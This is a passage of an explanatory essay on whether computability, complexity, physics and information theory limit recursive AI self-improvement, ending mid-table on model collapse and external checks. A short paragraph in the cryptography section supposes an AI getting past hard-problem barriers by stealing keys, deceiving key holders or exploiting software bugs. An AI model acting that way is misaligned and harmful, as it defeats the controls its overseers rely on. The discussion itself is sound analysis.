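Lu proves a general version of this for machines that change themselves. In Lu's framework, a layer is the set of yes-or-no problems that a machine with a given oracle can decide. If a self-modifying system eventually gives the right answer for every input, the problem it solves was already in the layer where it started. This holds even if the system rewrites its problem-solver, its tests for improvement, and the part that designs its improvements, because one fixed machine can imitate the whole process by treating these parts as data and updating them step by step. The system therefore cannot solve the halting problem of its own layer, however many times it revises itself.

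The theorem covers deterministic systems that give exact answers, and it assumes that every revision is computable from the layer's resources. Answers from people, experiments or other machines count as extra resources. A machine that gained access to a halting oracle could reach a higher layer without changing its code, by passing questions to the oracle. Training on a fixed, finite set of data cannot raise a machine to a higher layer, because a program in the original layer could contain the same data from the start.

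For an ordinary computer, staying in its layer means only that it never solves an uncomputable problem. The lowest layer contains perfect chess and everything else a program could decide. Lu stresses that the theorem does not limit practical improvement. In Lu's example, a machine stores more and more answers in a table, so the range of questions it can answer quickly grows without end. Good's ultraintelligent machine would also fit in this layer if human thought is computable, because it only has to do better than people.

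In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite Lu's result under an earlier title and give it more weight. They write that repeated internal revision cannot produce the qualitative jump in capability that accounts of self-improvement often assume. They also conclude that Lu's result allows a machine to be "recursively self-improving" but not "unboundedly self-improving". This is right if the jump means solving uncomputable problems. However, most accounts of an intelligence explosion don't assume that machines will solve such problems, and a machine could pass every level of ability that interests people while staying in the lowest layer.

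A machine can also answer some questions one layer up if it doesn't have to indicate when its answer is final. For example, it can guess that a program runs forever, watch the program, and change the guess if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and always ends up correct, but while the program is still running, there is no general way to tell whether the guess is final. A classical theorem, which Lu cites, shows that the problems a machine can settle this way are exactly those it could decide with an oracle for its own layer's halting problem. If a computable rule always stopped the process at a correct answer, the machine could settle only problems in its original layer.

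## How far do running time and physics limit a more intelligent machine?

Some computable problems take longer to solve than anyone could wait. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require, classifies problems by how fast the number of steps grows as the input gets larger.

Suppose the hosts of a wedding must seat their guests at two tables and have a list of pairs who are feuding. They first ask whether any seating plan separates every pair. To find out, they seat one guest, put that guest's enemies at the other table, put those guests' enemies at the first table, and so on. If some guests are left over, they start again with one of them. If two enemies end up at the same table, no plan works. This question belongs to the class P, which contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time. Polynomial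 time means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

If no plan separates every pair, the hosts may ask whether one separates at least 900 pairs out of 1,000. Computer scientists call this kind of question Max-Cut, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it. A proposed plan can be checked quickly by counting the pairs it separates, so Max-Cut belongs to NP, the class of questions for which every "yes" has evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In 1972 the computer scientist Richard Karp proved that Max-Cut is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

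P and NP would then be the same class. Most experts think they are different, but nobody has published a proof. In November 2026, Aaronson put his confidence that they differ at 96% (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

### What a faster machine gains

The obvious method for Max-Cut is exhaustive search, which tries every plan. Each extra guest adds one binary choice, which doubles the number of plans. The table compares a computer that checks a trillion plans per second with one a million times faster.

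| Guests | Possible plans | A trillion plans per second | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1 second | 1 microsecond |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 13 days | 1 second |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years | 14 days |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 billion years | 40,000 years |

In the same amount of time, the faster machine can handle only about 20 more guests, because 2²⁰ is about a million. With a method whose steps grow as the square of the number of guests, it could handle 1,000 times as many. Quantum computers don't remove the exponential growth. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, needs about 2^(*n*/2) steps for *n* guests, so it can handle twice as many guests in the same number of steps.

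Better ideas can help more than faster hardware. In 2004 the computer scientist Ryan Williams found a way to solve Max-Cut by multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results found by its models, including a method for multiplying two *m*-by-*m* matrices in about *m*^(9/4) steps (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Together, the two methods would solve Max-Cut for *n* guests in about 2^(0.75*n*) steps, so 80 guests would take about as many steps as exhaustive search takes for 60. For 80 guests, this is as large a gain as making the computer a million times faster, ignoring overheads, which could be enormous. The number of steps still grows exponentially, so even with these methods, a computer a million times faster could handle only about 27 more guests in the same time.

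### Adams's argument from hardness

Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argued in 2025 that hard problems limit every mind, however intelligent. In the Pebblebed essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he wrote that neither mathematics nor computer science has a concept of intelligence solid enough to prove limits from, so debates about superintelligence rest on intuition. Hardness does have an exact definition, and a hardness result covers every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet.

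Many ordinary goals are hard in this sense. Adams's examples include finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities and choosing the most valuable items that fit into a bag. Adams concludes that both people and machines are "boxed in on all sides by hard problems". Engineers could also use such problems to build barriers around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. Adams thinks anyone who proposes extreme restrictions on AI should first offer a theory as rigorous as this one.

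The claim about intelligence is a little too strong. Intelligence has no agreed definition, but the Legg-Hutter measure is a formal one, and Leike and Hutter proved theorems about it. Hardness does have an advantage over that measure. Switching from one ordinary model of a computer to another changes running times by at most a polynomial, so a problem in P stays in P, whereas switching the reference machine can reverse the Legg-Hutter ranking of two agents.

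The more serious difficulty is that these results can't be used to compare minds. Max-Cut is equally hard for people and machines, but a machine could produce better seating plans than any human planner without solving the problem perfectly. Adams's argument works against the idea that a superintelligence could compute anything, but it has little force against Good's ultraintelligent machine, which only has to do better than people.

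### Worst cases and approximate answers

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P and NP differ, every polynomial-time method for Max-Cut fails on some guest lists, but those lists may be unusual. If the hosts can draw every feud as a line between two guests without any lines crossing, a polynomial-time method finds the best plan. The round-trip problem is NP-hard too, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter. A more intelligent machine might find useful structure in many more cases.

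An approximate answer is often enough. If the hosts toss a coin for each guest, they separate half the feuding pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that separates, on average, at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best plan does. It places the guests on a many-dimensional sphere, with feuding guests as far apart as possible, then cuts the sphere in half at random and seats the guests from each half at a separate table.

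For two feuding guests at an angle *θ*, the arrangement on the sphere scores (1 − cos *θ*)/2, and the random cut separates them with probability *θ*/180°. At 134 degrees the score is 0.847 and the probability is 0.744, or 87.8% of the score. No other angle gives a lower percentage. A seating plan is an arrangement that uses two opposite points of the sphere, so the best arrangement scores at least as high as the best plan. The random cut therefore achieves, on average, at least 87.8% of the best plan's score.

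Whether any polynomial-time method could do better depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, and the value of one determines the other. For example, a rule might require one clock to be three hours ahead of another. If all the rules are compatible, a solver can set one clock and work out the rest. Khot conjectured that when the clocks have enough hours, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which 99% of the rules can hold from puzzles in which at most 1% can.

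OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in 2026. As Aaronson explains, the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than methods like the one with the sphere is NP-hard. For Max-Cut, the threshold is the same 87.8%. Earlier proofs had shown NP-hardness only for guarantees above 94.1%. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, noted that the OpenAI work also includes a proof for Max-Cut that doesn't rely on the conjecture.

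The result is a precise example of Adams's argument. If P and NP differ, no machine, however intelligent, has a polynomial-time method that guarantees 88% of the best plan's score on every guest list. But a machine may lose little by this, since on any list the existing method's average result is at most 12.2% below the best plan, and on many lists it is closer.

Other problems stay hard even when a less efficient solution is acceptable. Suppose a school's exams would fit into three time slots without any student having two at once. In September 2026, Dor Minzer and two doctoral students published a proof that finding a timetable remains NP-hard even with a fixed number of extra slots, according to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026). The school could therefore have 50 slots and still lack a polynomial-time method that always works, though its own timetable might be easy to find.

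### When presumed hardness gives way

Most of these limits depend on the unproven assumption that P and NP differ. In 2026, AI models overturned one related assumption and strengthened the case for another.

The first was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, explains it with a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. The hypothesis was that the time needed to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule must grow exponentially with the number of switches.

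OpenAI's model refuted this in October 2026 by finding a method whose running time grows more slowly. However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method is still an exhaustive search for every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. That number has 39,457 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80, so no puzzle that anyone could write down became easier. Similarly, OpenAI's new method for multiplying whole numbers breaks a barrier from the 1960s, but for numbers with a trillion digits the improved formula saves less than one part in a trillion.

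In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of an algebraic analogue of the statement that P and NP differ. They concern the permanent, a quantity calculated from an *n*-by-*n* table of numbers by choosing one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying the chosen entries together, and adding up the products for all possible choices. The proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of operations that grows like a power of *n*. Aaronson's confidence that P and NP differ had fallen from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and this result raised it to 96%.

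A proved limit can still leave much room for improvement. Anthropic's proof shows that at least about exp(*c*(ln *n*)^(4/3)) operations are needed, for some constant *c*. If *c* is 1 and *n* is a million, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations, whereas the best known method needs about 2ⁿ, or 2^1,000,000. The theorem does not rule out a more intelligent machine finding a method anywhere between the two.

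Adams's example of cryptography depends even more on presumed hardness. A secure code must be hard to break for almost every randomly chosen key, and NP-hardness doesn't guarantee this because it only concerns the worst case. Cryptographers trust a code largely because capable people have tried and failed to break it, so a more intelligent attacker might succeed.

A partial example came in November 2026, when Anthropic published an algorithm that one of its internal Claude models had found for certain lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and one basic problem is to find the grid point closest to a given location. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that an internal OpenAI model proved earlier in 2026 that this problem is hard even if the answer may be wrong by a factor that grows as a power of the number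 of dimensions. But several codes designed to resist quantum computers use lattices with extra algebraic structure for efficiency, and Claude's algorithm exploits that structure.

The algorithm runs on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows roughly as *n*^(*c* log *n*), where *n* measures the size of each structured component. This growth is faster than any polynomial but much slower than an exponential. With *c* = 1 and base-2 logarithms, *n* = 1,024 gives 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while an exponential algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps would need 2¹⁰²⁴.

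The US standards based on such lattices remain unbroken for now. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that attacking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical. The standards keep *n* at 256 and increase security by adding components, while the new algorithm gains its advantage only as *n* grows. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, therefore advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and it is uncertain whether better versions will threaten the standards.

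There may also be unpublished results, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported speculation about them in late November. A proof that P and NP differ would not make any encryption easier to break. Even a proof that they are the same might provide only a method that takes *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be too slow to use.

A machine might also get past a barrier based on a hard problem without solving the problem. It might steal a key, deceive someone who has it, or find a mistake in the software. Cryptography can make solving the problem impractical, but its security also depends on closing these other routes.

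### Energy, matter and the speed of light

Physics limits computers whatever algorithms they use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second on 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the chip uses about 240,000 times the minimum.

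A human brain uses about 20 watts. At Landauer's limit, that is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, or about 70 million for each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. So energy doesn't seem to prevent machines from computing much more than a brain on the same power. Reversible steps erase nothing, so they could each use less energy than Landauer's limit, although correcting errors would still require some erasure.

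The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit on computing speed in the 1960s by combining quantum mechanics with the energy equivalent of mass, *mc*². A kilogram of matter can process at most *c*²/*h* bits per second, where *h* is Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰. An H100 module weighs roughly a kilogram and is about 10³² times slower than this limit, even if each of its operations counts as 1,000 bits. No practical machine is likely to come close, because it would have to use all the energy in its own mass for computing.

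Even a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Bremermann's limit since the Big Bang, would have processed only about 3.5 × 10⁹² bits. At one bit per seating plan, it could have checked every plan for 307 guests but not for 308. For larger guest lists, finding the best plan requires a better method than exhaustive search or a list whose structure makes the search easier.

The speed of light limits how large a machine can be if its parts have to work together quickly. Light travels about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a three-gigahertz processor. Signals in the fastest nerve fibres travel at roughly 100 metres per second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could have internal delays no longer than a brain's. A signal to the other side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds along the surface,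 and one from the Earth to the Sun takes more than eight minutes. A machine spread across the solar system could store and process much more than a compact one, but its distant parts could not make quick decisions together.

These limits also affect the claim that intelligence has no upper bound. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a maximum for the information that a region of given size and energy can contain. For a kilogram of matter in a sphere with a 10-centimetre radius, the maximum is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Only finitely many different machines can therefore fit into such a sphere, and on any consistent ranking, at least one of them is not surpassed by any other. The same is true of a sphere as large as a galaxy. Endless improvement would require ever more space or energy, and if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, only a finite amount of each is within reach.

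The claim that intelligence has no upper limit is therefore probably false for machines that anyone could build, even though some mathematical scales have no highest level. But the physical maximum seems to be so far above present hardware that it doesn't prevent machines from greatly exceeding people. How much intelligence a machine would gain by approaching that maximum depends on the task. In an exhaustive search, running 10³² times faster lets a machine handle only about 106 more binary choices in the same time.

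### Growth that levels off early

Self-improving machines might stop improving long before they reach these physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Ord (2026), distinguishes several ceilings where their growth could level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, and it could lose a game that was stacked against it. It might also be unable to predict chaotic systems. If errors in a forecast double every day, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely extends the forecast by only 20 days.

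The other limits could be much lower. A single star provides limited energy, and expanding to others would be slow. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits of computation, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best program that chip could run. Training data may lack information about some skills, especially those that people don't put into words. Progress might stall even earlier because of weaknesses in the machine that started it.

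Ord points out that people discussing an intelligence explosion sometimes assume it would continue until machines reached the limits of intelligence itself, and so treat the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If growth can stop at a lower ceiling, that assumption is unjustified, and two explosions that start from different designs could end at different levels. Ord doesn't claim that growth will stop early or estimate how high any of the ceilings are. Machines could still end up many orders of magnitude beyond their starting point.

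Growth can also slow down because each round of improvement takes time. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, which makes the researchers themselves twice as fast. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that speed would become infinite after four years.

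But suppose that every round takes at least a month, because factories have to make the chips and researchers have to test them. The first five doublings then take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each later one takes a month. After four years, the computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed grows by a factor of about 4,000 per year but never becomes infinite. Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, capability can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if the durations of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. A minimum duration makes this impossible, however large the gain in each round.

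Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Human researchers first produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over their work, rounds get shorter and growth speeds up, until rounds can't get any shorter and growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, growth slows as capability *A* approaches some ceiling *K*. A standard equation for this last phase is

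d*A*/d*t* = *kA* − *kA*²/*K*

Here *k* is the growth rate when capability is far below the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth is 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. At half the ceiling it is 50% slower, and at 90% it is 90% slower.

The ceiling would therefore be very hard to detect in advance. Suppose two machines start at a capability of 1, and one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000. Their initial growth rates differ by about 1%, much less than the uncertainty in current measures of AI progress. Even rapid, accelerating improvement would be weak evidence about how capable a machine could eventually become.

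## Does information theory stop a machine from improving itself?

A machine can become much more capable without gaining any information in the exact sense that information theory gives the word. Ord's list of ceilings includes training data that lacks the information a machine needs for some skill. Some writers go further and argue that a machine cut off from the world could not improve itself at all, because computing does not create information. They rely on two theorems, one about probabilities and one about the lengths of programs. Both theorems are correct, but they use "information" in that exact sense, so they don't rule out self-improvement.

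### What processing cannot add

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. Learning that an outcome with probability *p* has happened gives log₂(1/*p*) bits of information, and the entropy of X is the average over its possible outcomes:

H(X) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂(1/*p*(*x*))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

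Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose Ann tosses a fair coin and Ben reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The toss has 1 bit of uncertainty and Ben's report leaves 0.47 bits, so the report carries 0.53 bits of information about the coin. If Carl passes on Ben's report correctly 90% of the time, his version matches the coin 82% of the time and carries 0.32 bits.

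The data-processing inequality covers every chain of this kind. If Z depends on X only through Y, which mathematicians write as X → Y → Z, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

However clever Carl is, his version cannot reveal more about the coin than Ben's report does. In self-improvement, X could be a fact about the world, Y everything a machine has learned so far, and Z a successor that the machine designs without further input. The successor cannot contain more information about X than the machine had.

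The theorem about programs uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string. If a program *f* turns *x* into *f*(*x*), then

K(*f*(*x*)) ≤ K(*x*) + K(*f*) + *c*

where *c* is a fixed number of bits. This is because one way to print *f*(*x*) is to print *x* and then run *f* on it.

### The logarithmic bound

Suppose a program rewrites itself *n* times and receives no input. Anyone could reproduce the final version from the original program, the number *n* and a short instruction to run that many rounds. The final version's complexity therefore exceeds the original's by at most the length of a description of *n*, about log₂ *n* bits plus smaller terms. A million rounds add at most roughly 20 bits, however long the original program was.

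The computer scientist Matt Mahoney used this bound to argue that self-improvement gains little, an argument summarised in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Mahoney gives each output a score, and says that a program has a goal if its score keeps rising as it gets more time. A self-improving program prints a successor that is better at reaching the same goal, the successor prints another, and so on forever. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than a multiple of log *n*. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such programs may be possible in theory but could gain very little knowledge in practice.

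The definition covers only closed systems. In *A model of RSI*, a mailing-list post, Denis (2008) quotes Mahoney as saying that recursive self-improvement uses no external information that was not available at the start. Mahoney therefore excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. Denis also objected that a program that rewrites itself is not really different from one that changes its data. Mahoney agreed, and wrote that under the draft paper's definitions, a self-improving program was no different from an ordinary program whose output improves with more time.

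A few months earlier, Mahoney (2008) had listed arguments on both sides in *Is there a model for RSI?*. One argument against self-improvement was that a Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity. Peter de Blanc replied with a counterexample, which McCabe (2008) quotes in a reply with the same title. A machine builds a copy of itself and raises the copy's serial number by one. Only finitely many machines have a complexity below any given level, while the serial numbers never run out, so some machine in the line must build one more complex than itself. But a closed line of machines can add hardly any more complexity than it takes to count the generations, and writing the serial number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits.

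McCabe accepted the theorem but denied that Kolmogorov complexity matters for AI. A billion PCs have almost the same complexity as one, because "a billion of these" is a short description, but they can do far more work. *Complexity and Intelligence*, an online essay on the same objection, warns that the word "complexity" also suggests a huge machine with countless gears. A machine can be complex in that everyday sense even if a short program could generate its whole design.

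A participant in the online discussion *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self* points out that a better program need not have a longer description either. Sorting a list of 20 names by trying every order until one is alphabetical can take 2.4 × 10¹⁸ attempts, while a good sorting method needs fewer than 100 comparisons. Both programs are a few lines long, so a machine that replaced the bad method with the good one would become far faster with almost no increase in complexity.

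Another participant avoids this objection by reconstructing the argument around the shortest program that keeps its errors below some level, and concludes that any program with fewer errors must be longer. The better program indeed cannot be shorter, because it would then have been the shortest program at the original level too. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a machine that starts out longer than it needs to be, and nobody has reason to think that a real AI system is the shortest program with its abilities.

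The bound's one real consequence is that a closed machine can't become a much more general predictor in Legg's sense, because Legg showed that more general predictors must be more complex. But this limit matters only for sequences that nobody could generate in practice.

Mahoney also lists the argument that an agent able to produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent. Yampolskiy turns it into a short proof. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was one of the program's own steps, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption.

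This is correct if "can solve" means with unlimited time, and Lu's theorem about self-modification within one layer is a more general version of the same point. The claim fails when time is limited. Suppose a machine needs a day to answer a question, and takes a year to design a successor that needs a second. Designing the successor isn't worthwhile for a single question, but 1,000 questions would take the original machine 1,000 days, while designing the successor and having it answer them would take a year and 17 minutes.

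A closed process that improves speed may still run out of improvements quickly. Yampolskiy describes a program that makes other programs faster and then processes its own code. As an illustration, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with later passes eventually changing nothing. Such a program stops because its method can't produce any more improvements, not because of a law about information.

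### Learning chess from the rules

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules alone by playing millions of games against itself. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asks where the information in AlphaZero came from. The rules of chess and the learning method are easy to describe, but the trained network takes up megabytes and contains knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. Yet a short program could reproduce the network by repeating the training with the same random choices, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low, and by that measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

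The data-processing inequality doesn't explain this any better. It limits what a machine can learn about something uncertain, but the rules of chess already determine the best moves in every position, so an observer who knew the rules and had unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about strategy. The same reasoning suggests that synthetic data, meaning training examples that a computer generates from existing material, should be useless, but developers have found it helpful.

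Finzi and colleagues attribute the problem to that imaginary observer. Both classical measures assume unlimited computing power, which makes the rules of chess equivalent to a complete guide to perfect play. For anyone with limited time, the two are very different, and much of AlphaZero's training went into turning the rules into something closer to that guide.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates the difference between the information a list contains and the information a reader can use, with a list that has a single 1 among many 0s. If the list has 1,024 entries, it contains 10 bits of information about the position of the 1. A reader who has time to check only half the entries gains 5.5 bits on average. Half the time the reader finds the 1 and gains all 10 bits, and otherwise the reader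 rules out half the positions and gains one bit. Checking more entries makes more of the information usable without adding any to the list.

### Structure and randomness under a time limit

To measure what an observer can learn in limited time, Finzi and colleagues define two quantities, epiplexity (short for "epistemic complexity") and time-bounded entropy. They start with a source of data X and a time limit T, and consider every program that can work out the probability of any possible data within the limit. Each program P gives a description of the data in two parts: the program itself, and the data in a code that uses fewer bits for whatever the program considers likely. The best program, P*, is the one that minimises the expected total length

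|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The epiplexity S_T(X) is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy H_T(X) is the expected length of the second part when P* supplies the probabilities. Epiplexity therefore measures the structure that the observer can find, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that three programs are available for a file of a million bits:

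| Program | Its length in bits | Bits for the data | Total | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats each bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 second |
| Uses common patterns | 10,000 | 700,000 | 710,000 | 1 minute |
| Uses rare patterns too | 200,000 | 450,000 | 650,000 | 1 hour |

With a limit of one hour, the third program is best, so the epiplexity is 200,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 450,000. With a limit of one minute, the second program is best and the figures are 10,000 and 700,000. An observer with less time finds less structure and more apparent randomness in the same file.

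Under this definition, computing can create information. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, the classical entropy of the output is at most 256 bits. Assuming secure generators exist, Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy, which measures its unpredictability, is close to its full length, while its epiplexity, which measures how much there is to learn from it, stays close to a small constant.

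Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simpler method adds up the gap between the network's current loss and its final loss over all the training tokens. If the loss falls in a straight line from 3 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the estimate is 500,000 bits. The estimate is near zero if the loss never falls, because the network has found no structure. It is also low if the loss drops at once and then stays flat, because the structure was simple. A stricter method encodes how one network learns from text that another generates. It usually gives lower estimates but tends to rank datasets similarly.

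They tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each one is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, in which every cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues started with random rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules:

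| Rule | What each cell does | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Becomes the opposite of its left neighbour | Loss fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Copies its left neighbour if it and its right neighbour are both 0; otherwise becomes the opposite of its left neighbour | Loss did not fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps its value if both neighbours are 0; otherwise flips | Loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

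Rule 15 moves the pattern one place to the right at each step and reverses every value, so after an even number of steps the original pattern reappears in a new place. Rule 30 scrambles the row. Rule 54 produces complicated behaviour that a network can partly learn. The three rules are equally short and take the same number of steps to run, yet only rule 54 produced much structure for the networks to learn.

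A few lines of ordinary code would predict all three rules perfectly in this experiment, because 48 steps on 64 cells take only 3,072 simple updates. Finzi and colleagues therefore overstate their finding when they describe rule 30's output as intractable to predict with limited computation. The output was effectively random for these networks under this training. The test is good evidence that what a system can learn from data depends on the system, but its results are not fixed properties of the rules.

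Even the order of the data can matter, although it makes no difference to the total information under the classical measures. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games that listed either the moves followed by the final position, or the final position followed by the moves. The first order is easier because playing through the moves gives the final position. With enough computing power, the second order led to higher time-bounded entropy and epiplexity, which suggests that the harder task made the networks learn more about the game.

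High epiplexity does not guarantee that what a network learns will be useful elsewhere. A network might learn a great deal about rule 54 that does not improve its translations from French. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity measures how much structure a model extracts, not whether the structure suits a particular task. They also prove, assuming secure cryptography is possible, that the epiplexity of some data sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, but natural data seem to contain far more structure than this guarantees. Their work counters the claim that computing can never create anything to learn, but it does not show that a machine can keep creating what it needs.

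### Training on one's own output

Zenil and colleagues raise a different difficulty. A model trained on another model's text may turn out different, but nothing in the training makes the difference an improvement. Suppose a language model writes a large amount of text and a successor learns to predict it. The successor's expected loss is lowest when its probabilities match the old model's, so the lowest-loss successor is an exact copy, mistakes included.

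Small differences between each model and the next can add up to harm. Suppose a model ends its stories in one of four ways, each equally often. Its successor learns from 100 of these stories and copies the proportions it finds, and each later model learns from 100 stories by the one before it. The chance that two stories have different endings starts at 75%. It falls by an average of 1% of its current value in each generation, because when an ending happens to come up less often in the 100 stories, the next model copies the lower proportion. After 100 generations the chance is about 27% on average, and after 500 it is about 0.5%. By then nearly all the stories have the same ending, which is determined by chance.

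This is a simple case of model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output lose variety or accuracy over successive generations. Rare events are especially likely to disappear. Zenil and colleagues emphasise that the calculation applies to repeated copying, not to neural networks in general. In other studies, keeping the original data, adding new data or correcting the generated text prevented the decline.

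Outside correction can also become rarer and still be enough. In the simplest model, the next generation's probabilities are a mixture of the true ones, P, and the current model's, Q:

Q_(t+1) = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Each round multiplies the remaining error by 1 − α_t. If α_s = 1/(s+2) in round *s*, counting from zero, the outside share starts at a half and then falls to a third, a quarter and so on. After *t* rounds, the fraction of the initial error that remains is

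1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t*+1) = 1/(*t*+1)

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The error vanishes in the end, even though the outside share does too. But the share can shrink too fast. If it is 1/(s+2)² instead, the same kind of cancellation leaves (*t*+2)/(2(*t*+1)), which never falls below a half.

| Rounds completed | Error left with shares 1/(s+2) | Error left with shares 1/(s+2)² |
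|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 10% | 55% |
| 99 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50.05% |

The error disappears if the outside shares add up to infinity, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … do. A small share can also represent a large amount of evidence. In a finite-sample example from Zenil and colleagues, the training set grows as (*t*+2)². The outside share shrinks as 1/(*t*+2), but the expected number of outside examples grows from two to three, four and so on.

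The paper first appeared in January 2026, and the revised version corrects two claims that were too strong. The first was that the outside share must stay above some positive level in every generation. The example with 1/(s+2) disproves this. The second was that a preference for short programs lets a learner escape the data-processing inequality. Zenil and colleagues now accept that it doesn't, but argue that it can help a learner find more of the information already in its data. They also reject the idea that entropy must fall by a fixed amount in every generation of copying, because a model that always gives the same answer has no variety left to lose.

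### Checks from outside the model

On this account, a self-improving system needs a test of success that does not just repeat its current beliefs. The test need not come from people. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, but it was not a closed loop in this sense, because the rules of chess determined who won each game it played against itself. Similarly, a model can write its own proofs while a proof checker rejects the invalid ones, or rewrite a program while a clock measures whether the new version is faster.

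Zenil and colleagues compared closed and checked loops in a small experiment. They drew 48 hidden rules from a list of 11,250, each of which generates a sequence of 0s and 1s. A learner saw eight symbols, chose a rule that fitted them, and could then add one symbol to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Where the new symbol came from | Accuracy on later symbols | Rules identified |
|---|---|---|
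| The learner's own prediction | 53.8% | 1 of 48 |
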